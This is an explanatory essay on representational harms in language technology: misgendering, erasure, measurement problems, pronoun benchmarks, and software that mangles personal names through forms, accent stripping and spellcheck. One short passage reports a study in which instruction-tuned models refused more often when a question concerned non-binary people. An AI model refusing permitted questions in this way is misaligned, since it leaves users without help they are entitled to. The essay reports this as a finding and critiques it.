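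The draft arguably meets Blodgett and colleagues' definition, because it treats Robin as a man despite what Robin wrote on the form, and so fails to recognise non-binary people. But their explanation of why such failures matter does not cover this case, because nobody can pick up beliefs from a deleted file. The draft is harmful only on the stronger view that a false or disrespectful depiction is bad regardless of its effects.

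On Chien and Danks's account, the draft did no harm because nobody's thoughts or feelings changed. Some people will find it harder to accept that there would still have been no harm if Robin had read the draft and shrugged, and nobody else had seen it.

The speech-act framework supports two conflicting answers. If entrenchment happens when the system generates an output, the harm was complete before the organisers deleted the file. But Corvi and colleagues also argue that software has no intentions, so the meaning of its output depends on "uptake", a human's interpretation of it. On that view, the draft had no meaning yet because nobody had interpreted it, and it is hard to see how it could have erased anyone or entrenched anything.

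The simplest fix would be to say that entrenchment starts when somebody reads the output. This would change almost nothing in a live chat, where the user reads the text as it appears, but it would matter a lot for documents, logs and database entries that may sit unread for years.

Even if someone reads the text, calling Robin "he" might not count as harmful under Corvi and colleagues' framework. When they discuss the sentence "She is stupid and worthless", they deny that "she" explicitly connects the person to a gender, since the reader has to infer that someone who goes by "she" is a woman. By the same reasoning, "he" does not explicitly call Robin a man. The wrong pronoun still conflicts with what Robin asked for, but their framework would need a further explanation of why that conflict involves a social hierarchy.

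The deleted draft is probably best seen as harmless in itself but good evidence of a harmful tendency. The same chatbot will presumably write similar introductions for other people, and some of those will be read. Audits rely on this inference. A researcher who generates 10,000 introductions to count the wrong pronouns may be the only person who reads them, but the count is useful because it helps predict errors in other outputs.

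### Harming and wronging

The feeling that something was still wrong with Robin's draft may have a different explanation. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) complain that researchers who write about algorithmic harm rarely define it, and that those who do tend to confuse it with wrongdoing. They follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defines harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning the things that person has a stake in. To wrong someone is to treat them unjustly.

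A person can be harmed without being treated unjustly. If a company has good reasons to lay off an employee, and an automated system correctly identifies whom to let go, that employee is still harmed by losing an income.

Diberardino and colleagues adapt an example of a wrong without harm, in which a person applies to two companies. The first company's algorithm rejects the applicant for belonging to a protected group. The second company offers a job, which the applicant preferred anyway and gladly accepts. The first company has discriminated against the applicant, who is no worse off for it. Feinberg thought few wrongs were entirely harmless.

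Robin's case may be another of them. The organisers asked for a pronoun and then used a tool that didn't use the answer. If they knew this would happen, they treated Robin carelessly, even if nobody opened the file. It is debatable whether this was bad enough to count as an injustice. Any complaint must be against the organisers or the developers, because software cannot wrong anyone. Diberardino and colleagues similarly point out that earthquakes harm people without wronging them, while a builder who ignores the risk of an earthquake may do both.

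Robin may also have been harmed after all. People can have a stake in almost anything, and Robin may have a stake in nobody ever producing a false description of them, even in private. Diberardino and colleagues acknowledge that this makes Feinberg's definition difficult to apply. He did separate harms from "hurts" and "offenses", which are unpleasant but do not necessarily set back an interest. A wrong pronoun that irritates a speaker for a minute is a hurt, but it becomes a harm if it happens so often that the speaker stops going to conferences.

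The distinction also helps explain Chien and Danks's claim that some representational harms are permissible. They imagine a model that depicts computer scientists only as white or Asian men. Adding other people to the pictures might make some boys a little less likely to imagine themselves in the job, which would count as a harm under Chien and Danks's definition. But they argue that boys have no legitimate claim to the extra encouragement they got from the old pictures. In Feinberg's terms, the change harms the boys without wronging them.

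Chien and Danks's other example is less convincing. They suggest, only as a possibility, that forcing a company to correct a model that uses the wrong pronouns might infringe the company's freedom of expression. Companies may well have such freedom, but it is not obvious that a company expresses anything through an error it did not intend.

Gautam and colleagues also use Feinberg's definition of harm, but their list of the harms of misgendering includes failures of respect, which look more like wrongs. The five-step argument might be stronger if its conclusion covered both harms and wrongs. A critic who cannot show that a web form affects anyone's beliefs about names can still argue that its makers treat people unjustly when the form rejects their real names as invalid. This argument does not need the steps about essentialism and hierarchy, but it requires an account of what the makers of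 a form owe the people who fill it in, and it does not cover people who never encounter the form.

The choice between the words "harm" and "wrong" also has practical consequences. Diberardino and colleagues argue that wronging someone creates stronger obligations than harming them does. In their view, developers should not build a system they can reasonably expect to wrong people. If they expect it only to do harm, as most medical treatments do to some extent, they may go ahead but should try to reduce the harm.

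### What to measure

If the harm lies in the depiction, researchers have to examine a system's outputs and know enough about the people depicted to recognise when an output demeans them. Blodgett and colleagues therefore recommend working with the communities a system affects and asking which ways of using language the system treats as normal. They warn that researchers who skip this may measure whatever is convenient. Researchers studying names could start by listing the kinds of name a system rejects or alters and asking people with those names what this means to them.

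Chien and Danks hold that researchers have to measure how a system affects people. They recommend questionnaires that psychologists have already validated, such as the Social Phobia Inventory for anxiety and the Decision Regret Scale for people who may have ruled out options too early. Researchers would need to give the questionnaires before and after someone uses a system, since a single score cannot show a change.

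This is difficult to do outside a laboratory. Users would soon tire of a questionnaire after every chat, and those who kept answering might be unusual. Some effects could take years to appear and would then be nearly impossible to trace to one conversation. Chien and Danks accept that researchers will often have to infer the mental changes from behaviour, such as whether people apply for certain jobs. So Chien and Danks may collect much of the same data as the researchers they criticise, though they would interpret it differently.

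Corvi and colleagues propose that annotators read outputs and label the acts they find. The annotators could be crowdworkers, people with relevant personal experience or another language model. Someone must first decide which hierarchies, groups and acts to include. The labels are meant to replace vague judgements about how offensive a sentence is with more specific ones, such as whether it compares a group to animals. Corvi and colleagues expect this to reduce disagreement among annotators but do not report a trial.

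Corvi and colleagues compare their approach with FairPrism, a set of 5,000 prompts and AI-generated replies that people have annotated for stereotyping and demeaning content. FairPrism includes remarks about individuals whose name or pronoun may lead readers to assume they belong to a group, so it classes "Sally is terrible at math" as stereotyping, though to a lesser extent than the same remark about women in general. Corvi and colleagues disagree because Sally isn't identified as a woman, or even as human, and may really be terrible at maths. They call this a harm of individual characterisation, separate from harms that concern social groups.

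That seems right for a single sentence, but an auditor could miss a pattern. Suppose a model writes school reports and describes pupils called Sally, Emma and Priya as weak at maths more often than pupils called Jack with the same marks. Each report concerns one child and mentions no group, so an annotator reading them one at a time would have no reason to label any as stereotyping. The bias only becomes visible when someone compares the reports across names. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers particular outputs rather than distributions, and would need some adaptation to cover both.

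Annotators count acts that Corvi and colleagues believe entrench hierarchies, and questionnaires record how individuals think and feel. Neither method would directly measure whether a hierarchy has become more entrenched. To test that, researchers would have to track differences in status or opportunity between groups over time and separate the effect of language software from other influences.

### Why practitioners leave published tools unused

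Researchers have published many datasets, benchmarks and other instruments for measuring representational harms, but the people who test commercial systems often cannot use them. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people between June and August 2024. The participants evaluate systems built on large language models, mostly at large technology companies and AI startups. No more than two had used the same instrument, and all 12 described problems that had stopped them from using one.

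The most common complaints were that an instrument did not measure what it was supposed to, or did not suit the system under test. One participant found that many examples in a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detection merely contained words about gender. Another said that every public benchmark their team used had a few rows that made no sense, which made them doubt the rest. Several had built their own tests because the published ones were too general, for example covering casual chat when the product was for workplaces.

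An earlier paper on the same interviews, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), reports that 11 of the 12 interviewees mentioned problems with validity and 11 mentioned a poor fit with their own system. Nine thought representational harms required more or different information than other harms, such as privacy violations. Six were uncomfortable with public benchmarks because a model may have seen the test material during training, in which case a good score would mean little.

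Results were also hard to interpret. A participant complained to Harvey and colleagues that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide at what point that number becomes a problem. Some participants gave low priority to harms they did not know how to fix, since measuring them would not lead to anything.

Other obstacles had little to do with the quality of the instruments. Companies could not send customers' data to outside tools, or use a dataset because of its licence. Some participants found it quicker to make an instrument than to search for an existing one. Companies also faced less commercial pressure to measure representational harms than to find out whether a product worked badly for some customers. According to the earlier paper, some participants' colleagues thought current models so unlikely to produce openly demeaning text that checking was pointless. That reasoning would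 overlook most of the cases that concern Gautam and colleagues, because a wrong pronoun or a rejected surname can appear in polite text.

The interviews cannot show how common these problems are. Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 practitioners and got one interview, so they recruited mainly through professional contacts, social media and referrals. People who had struggled with the instruments were probably more willing to take part. All the interviews were in English, and one participant had given up on developing an instrument for a smaller European language because so few people were likely to adopt it.

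Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers define a harm precisely before they build an instrument to measure it. Their example is stereotypes, which can be negative, neutral or positive. A test that works well for negative stereotypes may perform poorly if the user's definition also includes positive ones. They also suggest that designers publish typical scores for well-known datasets, so that users can compare their own results against them, and build instruments in separate parts that companies can adapt. A company that adapts an instrument would have to check that it still measures the right thing.

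## Erasure of identities

Erasure is harder to measure than most representational harms because the evidence is often an omission. An annotator can spot a slur by reading the sentence that contains it, but cannot tell that a person's gender has been left out of a text without knowing what the text should have contained. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) lists six things an investigator has to specify before calling such an omission erasure.

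### A definition with six components

Under one definition, an output erases something by emphasizing it less than a better output reflecting the same information would. The other output is better because it does less to repeat a pattern, usually an injustice, that people ought not to repeat.

Suppose Robin, the non-binary speaker from the earlier example, sends the conference a biography that begins "Robin is a non-binary poet from Leeds". A program extracts personal details from the speakers' biographies for a database. Under gender it can enter only "male" or "female", and for Robin it enters "male". Liu and colleagues mention a system like this without working it through, but their components would apply as follows:

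| Component | Meaning | Robin's case |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the system may have erased | Robin's gender identity, and non-binary identities generally |
| Object of analysis | Where the investigator looks for erasure | The entry "male" |
| Background conditions | Social, historical or past patterns that ought not to be repeated | Institutions' habit of recognising only two genders |
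| Base knowledge | Information that the output should reflect | Robin's biography, including the word "non-binary" |
| Alternative | An output that reflects the same information but repeats the pattern less | The entry "non-binary" |
| De-emphasis | How the target loses prominence compared with the alternative | A false label replaces the identity Robin stated |

The program's inability to enter "non-binary" does not rule out erasure, because Liu and colleagues allow alternatives that a system cannot produce. Otherwise developers could avoid the charge of erasure by offering fewer labels.

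If Robin had not mentioned gender in the biography, "non-binary" would be as much a guess as "male", and the better entry would be "not stated". Base knowledge is harder to define for a general chatbot, because users expect it to know about the world and may disagree about how much it should know.

A system can de-emphasise something without leaving it out. In Liu and colleagues' main example, a news summary reports that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", which mentions the police but obscures the fact that they killed him. Adding false information can have a similar effect. When the diver Tom Daley announced in 2013 that he was in a relationship with a man, he said he still fancied girls, but most British newspaper reports called him gay. Liu and colleagues cite research arguing that this erased his bisexuality.

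Language technology can also erase a language variety, a topic, a piece of history or one individual. Whatever groups an employee belongs to, a program that summarises meetings might erase her by leaving out her contribution if her colleagues have routinely overlooked her.

### Other definitions

Earlier definitions are shorter but harder to apply. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, a 2022 paper by Sunipa Dev and colleagues, defines erasure as "the lack of adequate representation of members of a particular social group". Applying this definition depends on what counts as "adequate", and Liu and colleagues could not find a more precise account of the term in the paper. They reviewed nine NLP papers that define or measure erasure. Most of these papers referred to some background injustice, though often only in general terms such as "existing power structures", and few described what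 a better output would look like.

Corvi and colleagues define erasure more specifically, as output that presents a harmful social hierarchy as simpler or more uniform than it is, or that presents members of different groups as alike. Denying that bisexual people exist is an example of the first kind. The definition also covers statements that ignore differences in what groups need or have suffered, such as replying "No exceptions" to a group that asks for accommodations. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "erasure", since a person can oppose special treatment for a group while acknowledging that the group exists.

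The definition also covers only social groups and their members, so it excludes the overlooked employee. It probably includes Robin's entry, because Corvi and colleagues list failing to recognise an individual or group as one of their patterns. But an annotator who saw only the word "male" could not know it was wrong. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the investigator to name the base knowledge, which here means reading the biography.

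Corvi and colleagues provide a definition that annotators can apply without adapting it, while Liu and colleagues' is closer to a form that researchers fill out for each system. The form suits more situations, but two teams could fill it out differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same output.

### Omission, stereotyping and misrecognition

Liu and colleagues distinguish erasure from simple omission. In one of their examples, a news article about thieves who posed as police officers to rob tourists in Edinburgh gives some victims' nationalities and describes the thieves as southern European. A summary of the article omits these details. They do not call this erasure because they could not identify an unjust pattern that the omission repeats.

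The other article is about a white man accused of hitting a Black customer with a bottle in a Florida bar, after telling him the bar was not for Black people. In the summary, the victim is white, so the hate crime charge no longer makes sense. Liu and colleagues do call this erasure, on the grounds that American media often underreport or misreport racist attacks.

Stereotyping attributes a fixed, overgeneralised characteristic to a group. A chatbot that made every non-binary character in its stories a teenager with dyed hair would include non-binary people but stereotype them, and it would erase those who are older. Liu and colleagues say stereotyping and erasure often occur together because a stereotype hides the variety within a group.

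Misrecognition means putting someone in the wrong category, as when software misgenders a person. It doesn't always amount to erasure. In an example shared on social media in 2024, Claude and ChatGPT each included Yoshua Bengio, a man, in a list of three female deep learning researchers. Liu and colleagues argue that this erased the women who could have had his place, given the history of discrimination against women in science. They found it harder to argue that it erased Bengio's own gender, because they knew of no harmful pattern behind that mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that misgendering someone erases that person's gender identity, which is hard to reconcile with the Bengio case. Their analysis of Bengio fits the definition better because it accounts for the background conditions.

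Even a correct label can deny someone the chance to identify themselves. If the extraction program inferred from a photograph that Miaoran Li was male, the label would be correct and would not erase Li's identity, but Li would have had no say in it.

### Early research on gender

Gautam and colleagues write that inferring gender from names frequently misgenders trans people and erases non-binary people. They cite Os Keyes's *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), a critique of automatic gender recognition, software that guesses people's gender, mainly from images. Keyes also co-wrote Gautam and colleagues' paper, so the citation is not independent support, and evidence about images may not apply to names. Any program with only two labels erases non-binary people, but researchers have to measure how often it misgenders trans men and women.

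In 2021 Dev and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, published *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper surveyed non-binary people about software that finds names in text, works out whom a pronoun refers to, or translates. It also examined embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode words. The words with embeddings closest to those of "he" and "she" were related in meaning, but the closest to "xe" and "ze", newer pronouns (neopronouns) that some people use instead of "he", "she" or "they", were acronyms and Polish words. The model had evidently not learned to treat "xe" and "ze" as pronouns.

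Dev and colleagues proposed that this kind of erasure reinforces itself. Software trained on text with only two genders misgenders people, readers take its output as authoritative, writers then leave non-binary people out or stereotype them, and their writing becomes training data for more software. This hypothesis is plausible, but the embeddings are evidence only that training text affects software, not that software changes how people write.

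### Pronouns in newer models

Misgendering is easier to test than most erasure because it is obvious what the model should have written instead. In the 2023 benchmark MISGENDERED, one sentence states someone's pronouns, for example "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and the model fills a blank in the next sentence. Average accuracy was 75.9% for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on five newer models in July 2025. The table gives some of its results, in per cent. In the last column, the model saw a few worked examples first.

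| Pronoun | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 96.3 | 90.2 | 87.3 | 21.0 | 77.9 |
| they | 98.2 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 24.0 | 99.7 |
| xe | 96.1 | 100 | 71.5 | 46.5 | 92.6 |
| vi | 95.3 | 92.9 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 85.8 |

The best models have almost solved this task, but the 2023 average exaggerates the improvement because it includes much weaker models than ChatGPT, which already scored about 75% on neopronouns that year. DeepSeek-V3's low scores without examples more likely reflect a misunderstanding of the task than erasure, since the model did even worse on "he" than on "xe".

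Tang and colleagues also reversed the test, giving the model a sentence with a name and a pronoun and asking whether the person was male, female or non-binary. When the pronoun was a neopronoun, DeepSeek-V3 chose "non-binary" 99.5% of the time for female and neutral names, but only 70.1% for male names. The test counts "non-binary" as the only correct answer for anyone called "xe", even though a pronoun does not determine a person's gender. It therefore relies on the belief that language matches gender perfectly, which is part of the folk understanding that Cao and Daumé criticised.

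A single summary score can hide misgendering altogether. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, tested 22 models with eleven sets of pronouns. Their score for recognising pronouns is

$$GDR = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the model's average accuracy across the eleven sets and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A model that got every set right only 10% of the time would have a standard deviation of zero and a perfect score of 1. A model that was always right about "he" and "she" and 90% right about the other nine sets would score about 0.96. The formula rewards equal treatment, which a model can achieve by misgendering everyone equally often.

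Models do worse when a text mentions a second person. In one test from *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026), a passage might refer to a bartender as "xem" and a customer as "her", and the model has to complete a later sentence about the bartender. Gautam compared six open models with versions that had received further training, mostly on worked solutions to problems in maths, code and logic. Across this and five other pronoun tests, the training raised accuracy by a relative 31%, but left most models only just above chance on the tests where chance could be calculated. Some of the gain came from learning to follow instructions, which most of the original models had not been trained to do.

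In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) ran a similar test in German, where nouns for people usually show gender. The seven models they tested almost always matched "er" (he) and "sie" (she) to masculine and feminine nouns. After gender-neutral nouns, the models almost never preferred a neopronoun unless an earlier sentence had used it. Adding a second person to the text lowered accuracy for every pronoun, and most of the errors repeated the other person's pronoun. Because this also happened with "er" and "sie", it looks like a general failure to keep track of people, although results were still worst for neopronoun users.

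People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in blanks, so tests of rewriting are closer to ordinary use. For *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote 640 short texts, which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote as journalism or comedy. The models misgendered the main person less than 5% of the time when the original used "he" or "she". When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often introduced "he" or "she", usually in line with stereotypes.

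Some of these cases are debatable. One original calls a woman "Mrs. Thompson" and then "they", and the researchers counted the change to "she" as misgendering, although "Mrs." is a reason to write "she". Other cases are clearer. In a text where Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", the model changed the phrase to "her husband", apparently because it assumed that anyone with a husband is a woman. Gemini also changed a single roofer called "they" into "these guys", which removed the gender-neutral pronoun and turned one person into several.

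A model that refuses to discuss non-binary people avoids misgendering them, but if it still answers questions about men and women, its caution is a form of erasure. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) compares how 16 models and human raters associate physical descriptions with gender. Models trained to follow instructions refused significantly more often when the question concerned non-binary people. The paper suggests that training after the initial stage made some models oversensitive to the subject.

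GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and the other models in the pronoun tests date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their error rates may not apply to the chatbots people use at the end of 2026.

### Choosing a baseline

Researchers who test pronouns can compare each answer with the pronouns the person stated. Other studies of erasure have no such obvious standard. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023), Schwöbel and colleagues measured how likely a language model was to complete phrases such as "I live in" with the name of each country. As Liu and colleagues describe the method, they compared this probability with the country's share of the world's English speakers. The degree of underprediction for country $c$ is then

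$$r_c = \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

where $q_c$ is the country's share of English speakers and $p_c$ is the model's probability. If India had 10% of English speakers and the model gave it a probability of 2%, the model would underpredict India by a factor of five.

But if only 2% of the model's users lived in India, comparing against users would give a ratio of one, and the method would find no erasure. Liu and colleagues object that Schwöbel and colleagues do not make clear what background conditions they have in mind, so it is hard to say why English speakers are the right comparison. Someone concerned about the neglect of former colonies might prefer each country's whole population, which includes people who speak no English. It is also unclear whether the method measures the erasure of countries or of the English speakers who live in them. The ratio measures a difference between two distributions,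 but calling that difference erasure requires a reason to think the distributions should match.

### Doesn't every summary leave something out?

Leaving things out can't be enough for erasure, because every summary omits most of its source and every label ignores most of what is true of a person. If it were, the word would apply to all of them and be useless as a criticism. Liu and colleagues' background conditions address this problem well by explaining why leaving out a tourist's nationality may be harmless while getting a hate crime victim's race wrong is not. The disagreement then shifts to which patterns are unjust and whether a particular output repeats them.

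Software that polishes people's English can erase signs of their identity. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) had five small open models rewrite 1,490 texts, mostly in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English. "Kindly do the needful", for example, became "Please complete the task". When told to make a text more professional and grammatically correct, the models removed 53.1% of the expressions that the researchers had listed as characteristic of the Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian varieties, and 71.5% of those that expressed politeness or social position. The paper's headline rate is only about 10%, apparently because it averages in texts that contained none of these expressions.

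The loss of these expressions may look like erasure to someone who knows that employers have long treated Indian English as bad English, but like the help she asked for to an Indian manager writing to an American client. Navneet and colleagues did not ask speakers of these varieties for their views, so their figures measure how often the expressions disappeared but not whether the writers minded.

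People may also agree that an omission occurred but disagree about which version is better. Liu and colleagues admit that they do not know whether describing the thieves as southern European would improve the Edinburgh summary. An editor might leave that out to avoid encouraging prejudice. In Kotek and colleagues' study, the models sometimes changed "he" to "they" for a male florist or hairdresser, but never for a man in a stereotypically male job. The researchers did not count this change as misgendering, but a male hairdresser who is tired of people finding his job odd could reasonably call it erasure.

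The deepest disagreements are about the categories themselves. A person who believes there are only two genders will deny that the binary gender field continues an injustice, and can fill in Liu and colleagues' form accordingly. The form cannot show that this person is wrong, but it requires both sides to state their assumptions, so they can argue about history and ethics instead of the word "erasure".

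The background conditions also affect the five-step argument, because under this definition an output counts as erasure only if it repeats an undesirable pattern. The connection between erasure and injustice is therefore partly built into the definition. But Chien and Danks's distinction between reflecting an inequality and worsening it still applies. Evidence about pronoun errors cannot show whether the entry "male" in Robin's record makes anyone more likely to refuse to recognise non-binary people in future.

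## How language software flattens naming customs

The database that recorded Robin as male had no entry that fitted. A name field lets people type what they like, but the software behind it usually works best with a given name followed by an inherited family name, written in unaccented Latin letters and kept for life. Many names don't follow this pattern, and software often makes them fit by cutting, moving or replacing the parts that differ.

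### How names vary

Icelanders generally have no family name. The singer Björk's second name, Guðmundsdóttir, is a patronymic, a name based on the father's, meaning "daughter of Guðmundur". Guðmundur's own second name is Gunnarsson, because his father was Gunnar. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, uses this family as the opening example in its guidance on personal names. Icelandic telephone directories list people by given name, and Björk would not normally expect anyone to call her Ms Guðmundsdóttir. Patronymics were once common across Europe. Gautam and colleagues report that they were popular in Sweden until the nineteenth century.

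In Indonesia, Malaysia and parts of southern India, many people have only a given name. Spanish speakers commonly have two family names, one from each parent. María José Carreño Quiñones might be the daughter of Antonio Carreño Rodríguez and María Quiñones Marqués, so the pair changes with each generation. The family name comes first in China, Japan, Korea, Hungary and Vietnam, but people in Vietnam use the given name even on formal occasions, so Prime Minister Nguyễn Tấn Dũng was called Mr Dũng.

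Some names indicate a caste or a religion. W3C explains that in the Indian name Madurai Mani Iyer, Madurai is a town, Mani is the given name and Iyer is a caste. The Sikh names Singh and Kaur indicate a religion.

According to Gautam and colleagues, people may also take a new name when they marry or form another partnership, are adopted, enter a new stage of life or change gender. Chinese people who deal with foreigners often add a Western name, and some choose an English common noun, such as Cloud, Billboard, Shooting or Pray. On Chuuk, the Micronesian islands which Goodenough called Truk, each child's name is traditionally unique.

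A list of naming customs can also flatten them. W3C warns that its examples are simple cases and that practice within a single culture is usually more complicated. Gautam and colleagues point out that not everyone's name follows the local convention.

The best-known list of programmers' mistakes about names is McKenzie's (2010) essay *Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Names*, which gives 40 false assumptions, from "People have exactly one canonical full name" to "People have names." McKenzie, a programmer who had worked in Japan for several years, answered to any of six full names and found that many systems accepted none of them. He gives no evidence for the individual items, but offers to introduce sceptics to people whose names disprove them. Customs like those described above also contradict many of the assumptions.

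### Common names and common people

Developers often decide which names their software should handle by counting how many people have each one. The share of names this covers depends heavily on whether one counts people or distinct names. Gautam and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Weitman of first names in a hundred years of records from Israel's Population Registry. Names that occurred more than 100 times covered 91% of the people but made up only 2.93% of the distinct names.

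Suppose a developer includes only names with more than $T$ bearers, and let $n_i$ be the number of people with the $i$-th name. The list then covers these proportions of people and of names:

$$C_{\text{people}} = \frac{\sum_{n_i > T} n_i}{\sum_i n_i} \qquad C_{\text{names}} = \frac{\text{number of names with } n_i > T}{\text{number of names}}$$

With $T = 100$, the Israeli list covers 91% of people but only 2.93% of names. A name on the list has on average about 335 times as many bearers as a name off it, so the developer gains very little from each extra entry and has a good reason to stop adding them.

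Some groups are probably overrepresented in the 9% of people left out. Recent immigrants, for example, may have names that few others in the country share. The proportions also depend on local custom. If every name were unique, as in the Chuukese tradition, the list would cover nobody.

### From the form to the database

Two hypothetical women register as patients at a London hospital. Sóley Guðmundsdóttir is from Reykjavík. Wulan is from Yogyakarta, in Indonesia, and has only one name.

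The hospital's form asks for a first name and a last name, which assumes that everyone has both and that the last name is a family name. Common software tools build in the same split. Willison (2010), in *17th June 2010*, complained that Django, a popular framework for building websites, included it in its user account system.

Sóley can fill in both boxes, so nobody notices a problem. But the hospital then treats her patronymic as a family name, addressing her as Ms Guðmundsdóttir and filing her under G. If it uses last names to find relatives, it will miss her father, Guðmundur Gunnarsson, and her brother, whose last name is Guðmundsson. It will also match her with unrelated women whose fathers are called Guðmundur.

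Wulan cannot submit the form with the surname box empty. W3C reports that people in her position enter "." or "Mr." instead. She types a full stop, so a clerk who later opens her record can't tell whether her surname is missing, secret or unknown.

Programs that split full names automatically have a harder task. Cowan (2011), commenting on a draft of the W3C guidance, called the process "very error-prone", because a program can't determine whether a three-word name contains two given names and a family name or some other combination. A rule that treats the final word as the surname would turn María José Carreño Quiñones into Ms Quiñones, but Quiñones is her mother's family name and people wouldn't call her that.

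The next step is often to remove diacritics, the marks on letters such as ó and ö. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, lets a program split ó into a plain o and an accent. The program then deletes the accent, and Sóley becomes "Soley". But Unicode does not split ð into a d and a mark. If the program then deletes every character outside the English alphabet, Guðmundsdóttir becomes "Gumundsdottir". A better program replaces ð with d and produces "Gudmundsdottir". Both programs replace ó with o, although the two are different letters in Icelandic. Wulan's name has no diacritics, so this step does not change it.

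Romanisation, the writing of a name from another script in Latin letters, affects neither woman, since both already use the Latin alphabet. It can do more damage than removing an accent because it keeps only the sound, or an approximation of it. According to W3C, the Japanese family names 庄司, 庄子, 東海林 and 小路 can all become Shōji, so a reader who sees only "Shōji" can't tell which of the four it was. The characters don't always settle the pronunciation either, as some people read 東海林 as Tōkairin. Japanese forms therefore commonly ask for the name twice, once in its usual characters and once in a phonetic script.

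### Spelling correction

When a word is missing from a spellchecker's list, the program looks for similar words that are on it. One measure of similarity is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one word into the other. "Soley" is one letter away from "solely", and "Wulan" from "Wuhan".

A standard method combines similarity with frequency. If someone types $x$, the program picks the word $w$ that maximises

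$$P(w)\,P(x \mid w)$$

where $P(w)$ is how common the word is and $P(x \mid w)$ is the probability that someone who meant $w$ would type $x$. Suppose that writers meant "solely" 10,000 times in some large collection of text and left out the second l once in every 1,000 attempts. The collection also mentions a woman called Soley once. "Soley" then occurs 11 times, and 10 of these are slips. A program that corrects all 11 is right 91% of the time, and wrong every time it meets the woman's name. A capital letter in the middle of a sentence would be evidence in her favour, if the program took it into account.

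Microsoft's spellchecker made a famous error of this kind in 2007, when it did not recognise "Obama" and suggested "Osama". Mike Calcagno, who ran the company's language group, told The Irish Times (*Let me try to spell it out for you*) that the program suggested the nearest word that was not offensive, and that Osama was a common name. He said his team chose words for the dictionary by looking at those users added themselves, and at how often unknown words appeared on the internet and in text from the *Wall Street Journal* and the Associated Press.

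Under this method, a name has a better chance of being added if its bearers appear in the news, and fiction can help too. Office Watch's *Office ‘gets’ Game of Thrones* quotes Microsoft's statement that its 2014 updates included characters from the television series because their names had turned up in several of its sources. Microsoft also said that it cannot add everything.

People share responsibility for some of the results. In March 2009 the Republican committee in Washington, DC, issued a press release attacking an official named Vivek Kundra, whom it called "Vive Kendra". Language Log's *Cupertino Creep hits DC GOP* (2009) found that "Vive" and "Kendra" were Microsoft Word's first suggestions for his names, but Thierry Fontenelle of Microsoft replied in the comments that Word did not make the change by itself. Somebody must have accepted the suggestions. Phone keyboards often replace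 words as the user types, which gives people less chance to refuse.

When autocorrect changes a name, the sender may suffer too. Rashmi Dyal-Chand, a Northeastern University professor who has written about autocorrect and race, told The Irish Times (*Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters*) that she writes back to apologise when this happens in her emails, because the mistake makes her look as if she doesn't care.

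### The "I Am Not a Typo" count

The campaign I Am Not A Typo began in March 2024 with the finding that Microsoft's English (UK) dictionary rejected 41% of the baby names from England and Wales that the campaign tested. It has since published figures for other places and a later year. The table combines the campaign's results from Creative Moment's *'I Am Not A Typo' calls for tech giants to correct autocorrect*, the Irish Times article on Irish names, and a May 2025 press release in MadTech Mag (2025).

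| Babies' place and year of birth | Names tested | Names rejected | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2021 | 13,532 | 5,492 | 41% |
| Scotland, 2022 | 8,074 | 3,347 | 41% |
| Northern Ireland, 2022 | 3,367 | 1,430 | 42% |
| England and Wales, 2023 | 12,072 | 5,157 | 43% |

The birth data are official, but the campaign did the testing itself and ran the original tests only "on some devices". The rise from 41% to 43% does not show that the dictionary got worse, because parents chose a different set of names in 2023. By then the dictionary accepted Dua, Keir and Rishi, the names of a pop star and two prime ministers.

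These are percentages of names, so Weitman's distinction applies, and the proportion of babies with a rejected name was almost certainly much lower. Cambrian News reports that the dictionary rejected only seven of the 100 most common Welsh girls' names and six of the 100 most common boys' names. Among boys born in England and Wales in 2023, the most common rejected name was Zaviyar, with 156 bearers.

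The campaign says the errors disproportionately affect names of African, Asian, Scottish, Welsh and Irish origin. Its list of the ten most common rejected boys' names for 2023 includes Zayaan, Azaan, Nikodem and Macsen, but also Teddie and Finnley, which are new spellings of familiar English names. The list makes the campaign's claim plausible but doesn't show the rejection rate for each group.

The official Irish data leave out the *síneadh fada*, the accent in names such as Oisín, so the campaign tested "Oisin". Microsoft's dictionary might have rejected that spelling but accepted the name with its accent. In that case, the official records had altered the name before it reached any spellchecker.

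The polling company Censuswide surveyed UK adults for the campaign and found that 41% had seen software change their name or mark it as wrong. The match with the original count is a coincidence. Of those affected, 61% had negative feelings about it, including discomfort, and one in ten called the technology racist. This is some evidence that the underline bothers people whose names it marks. It does not show whether other people come to see those names as foreign or wrong, which the argument about essentialist beliefs depends on.

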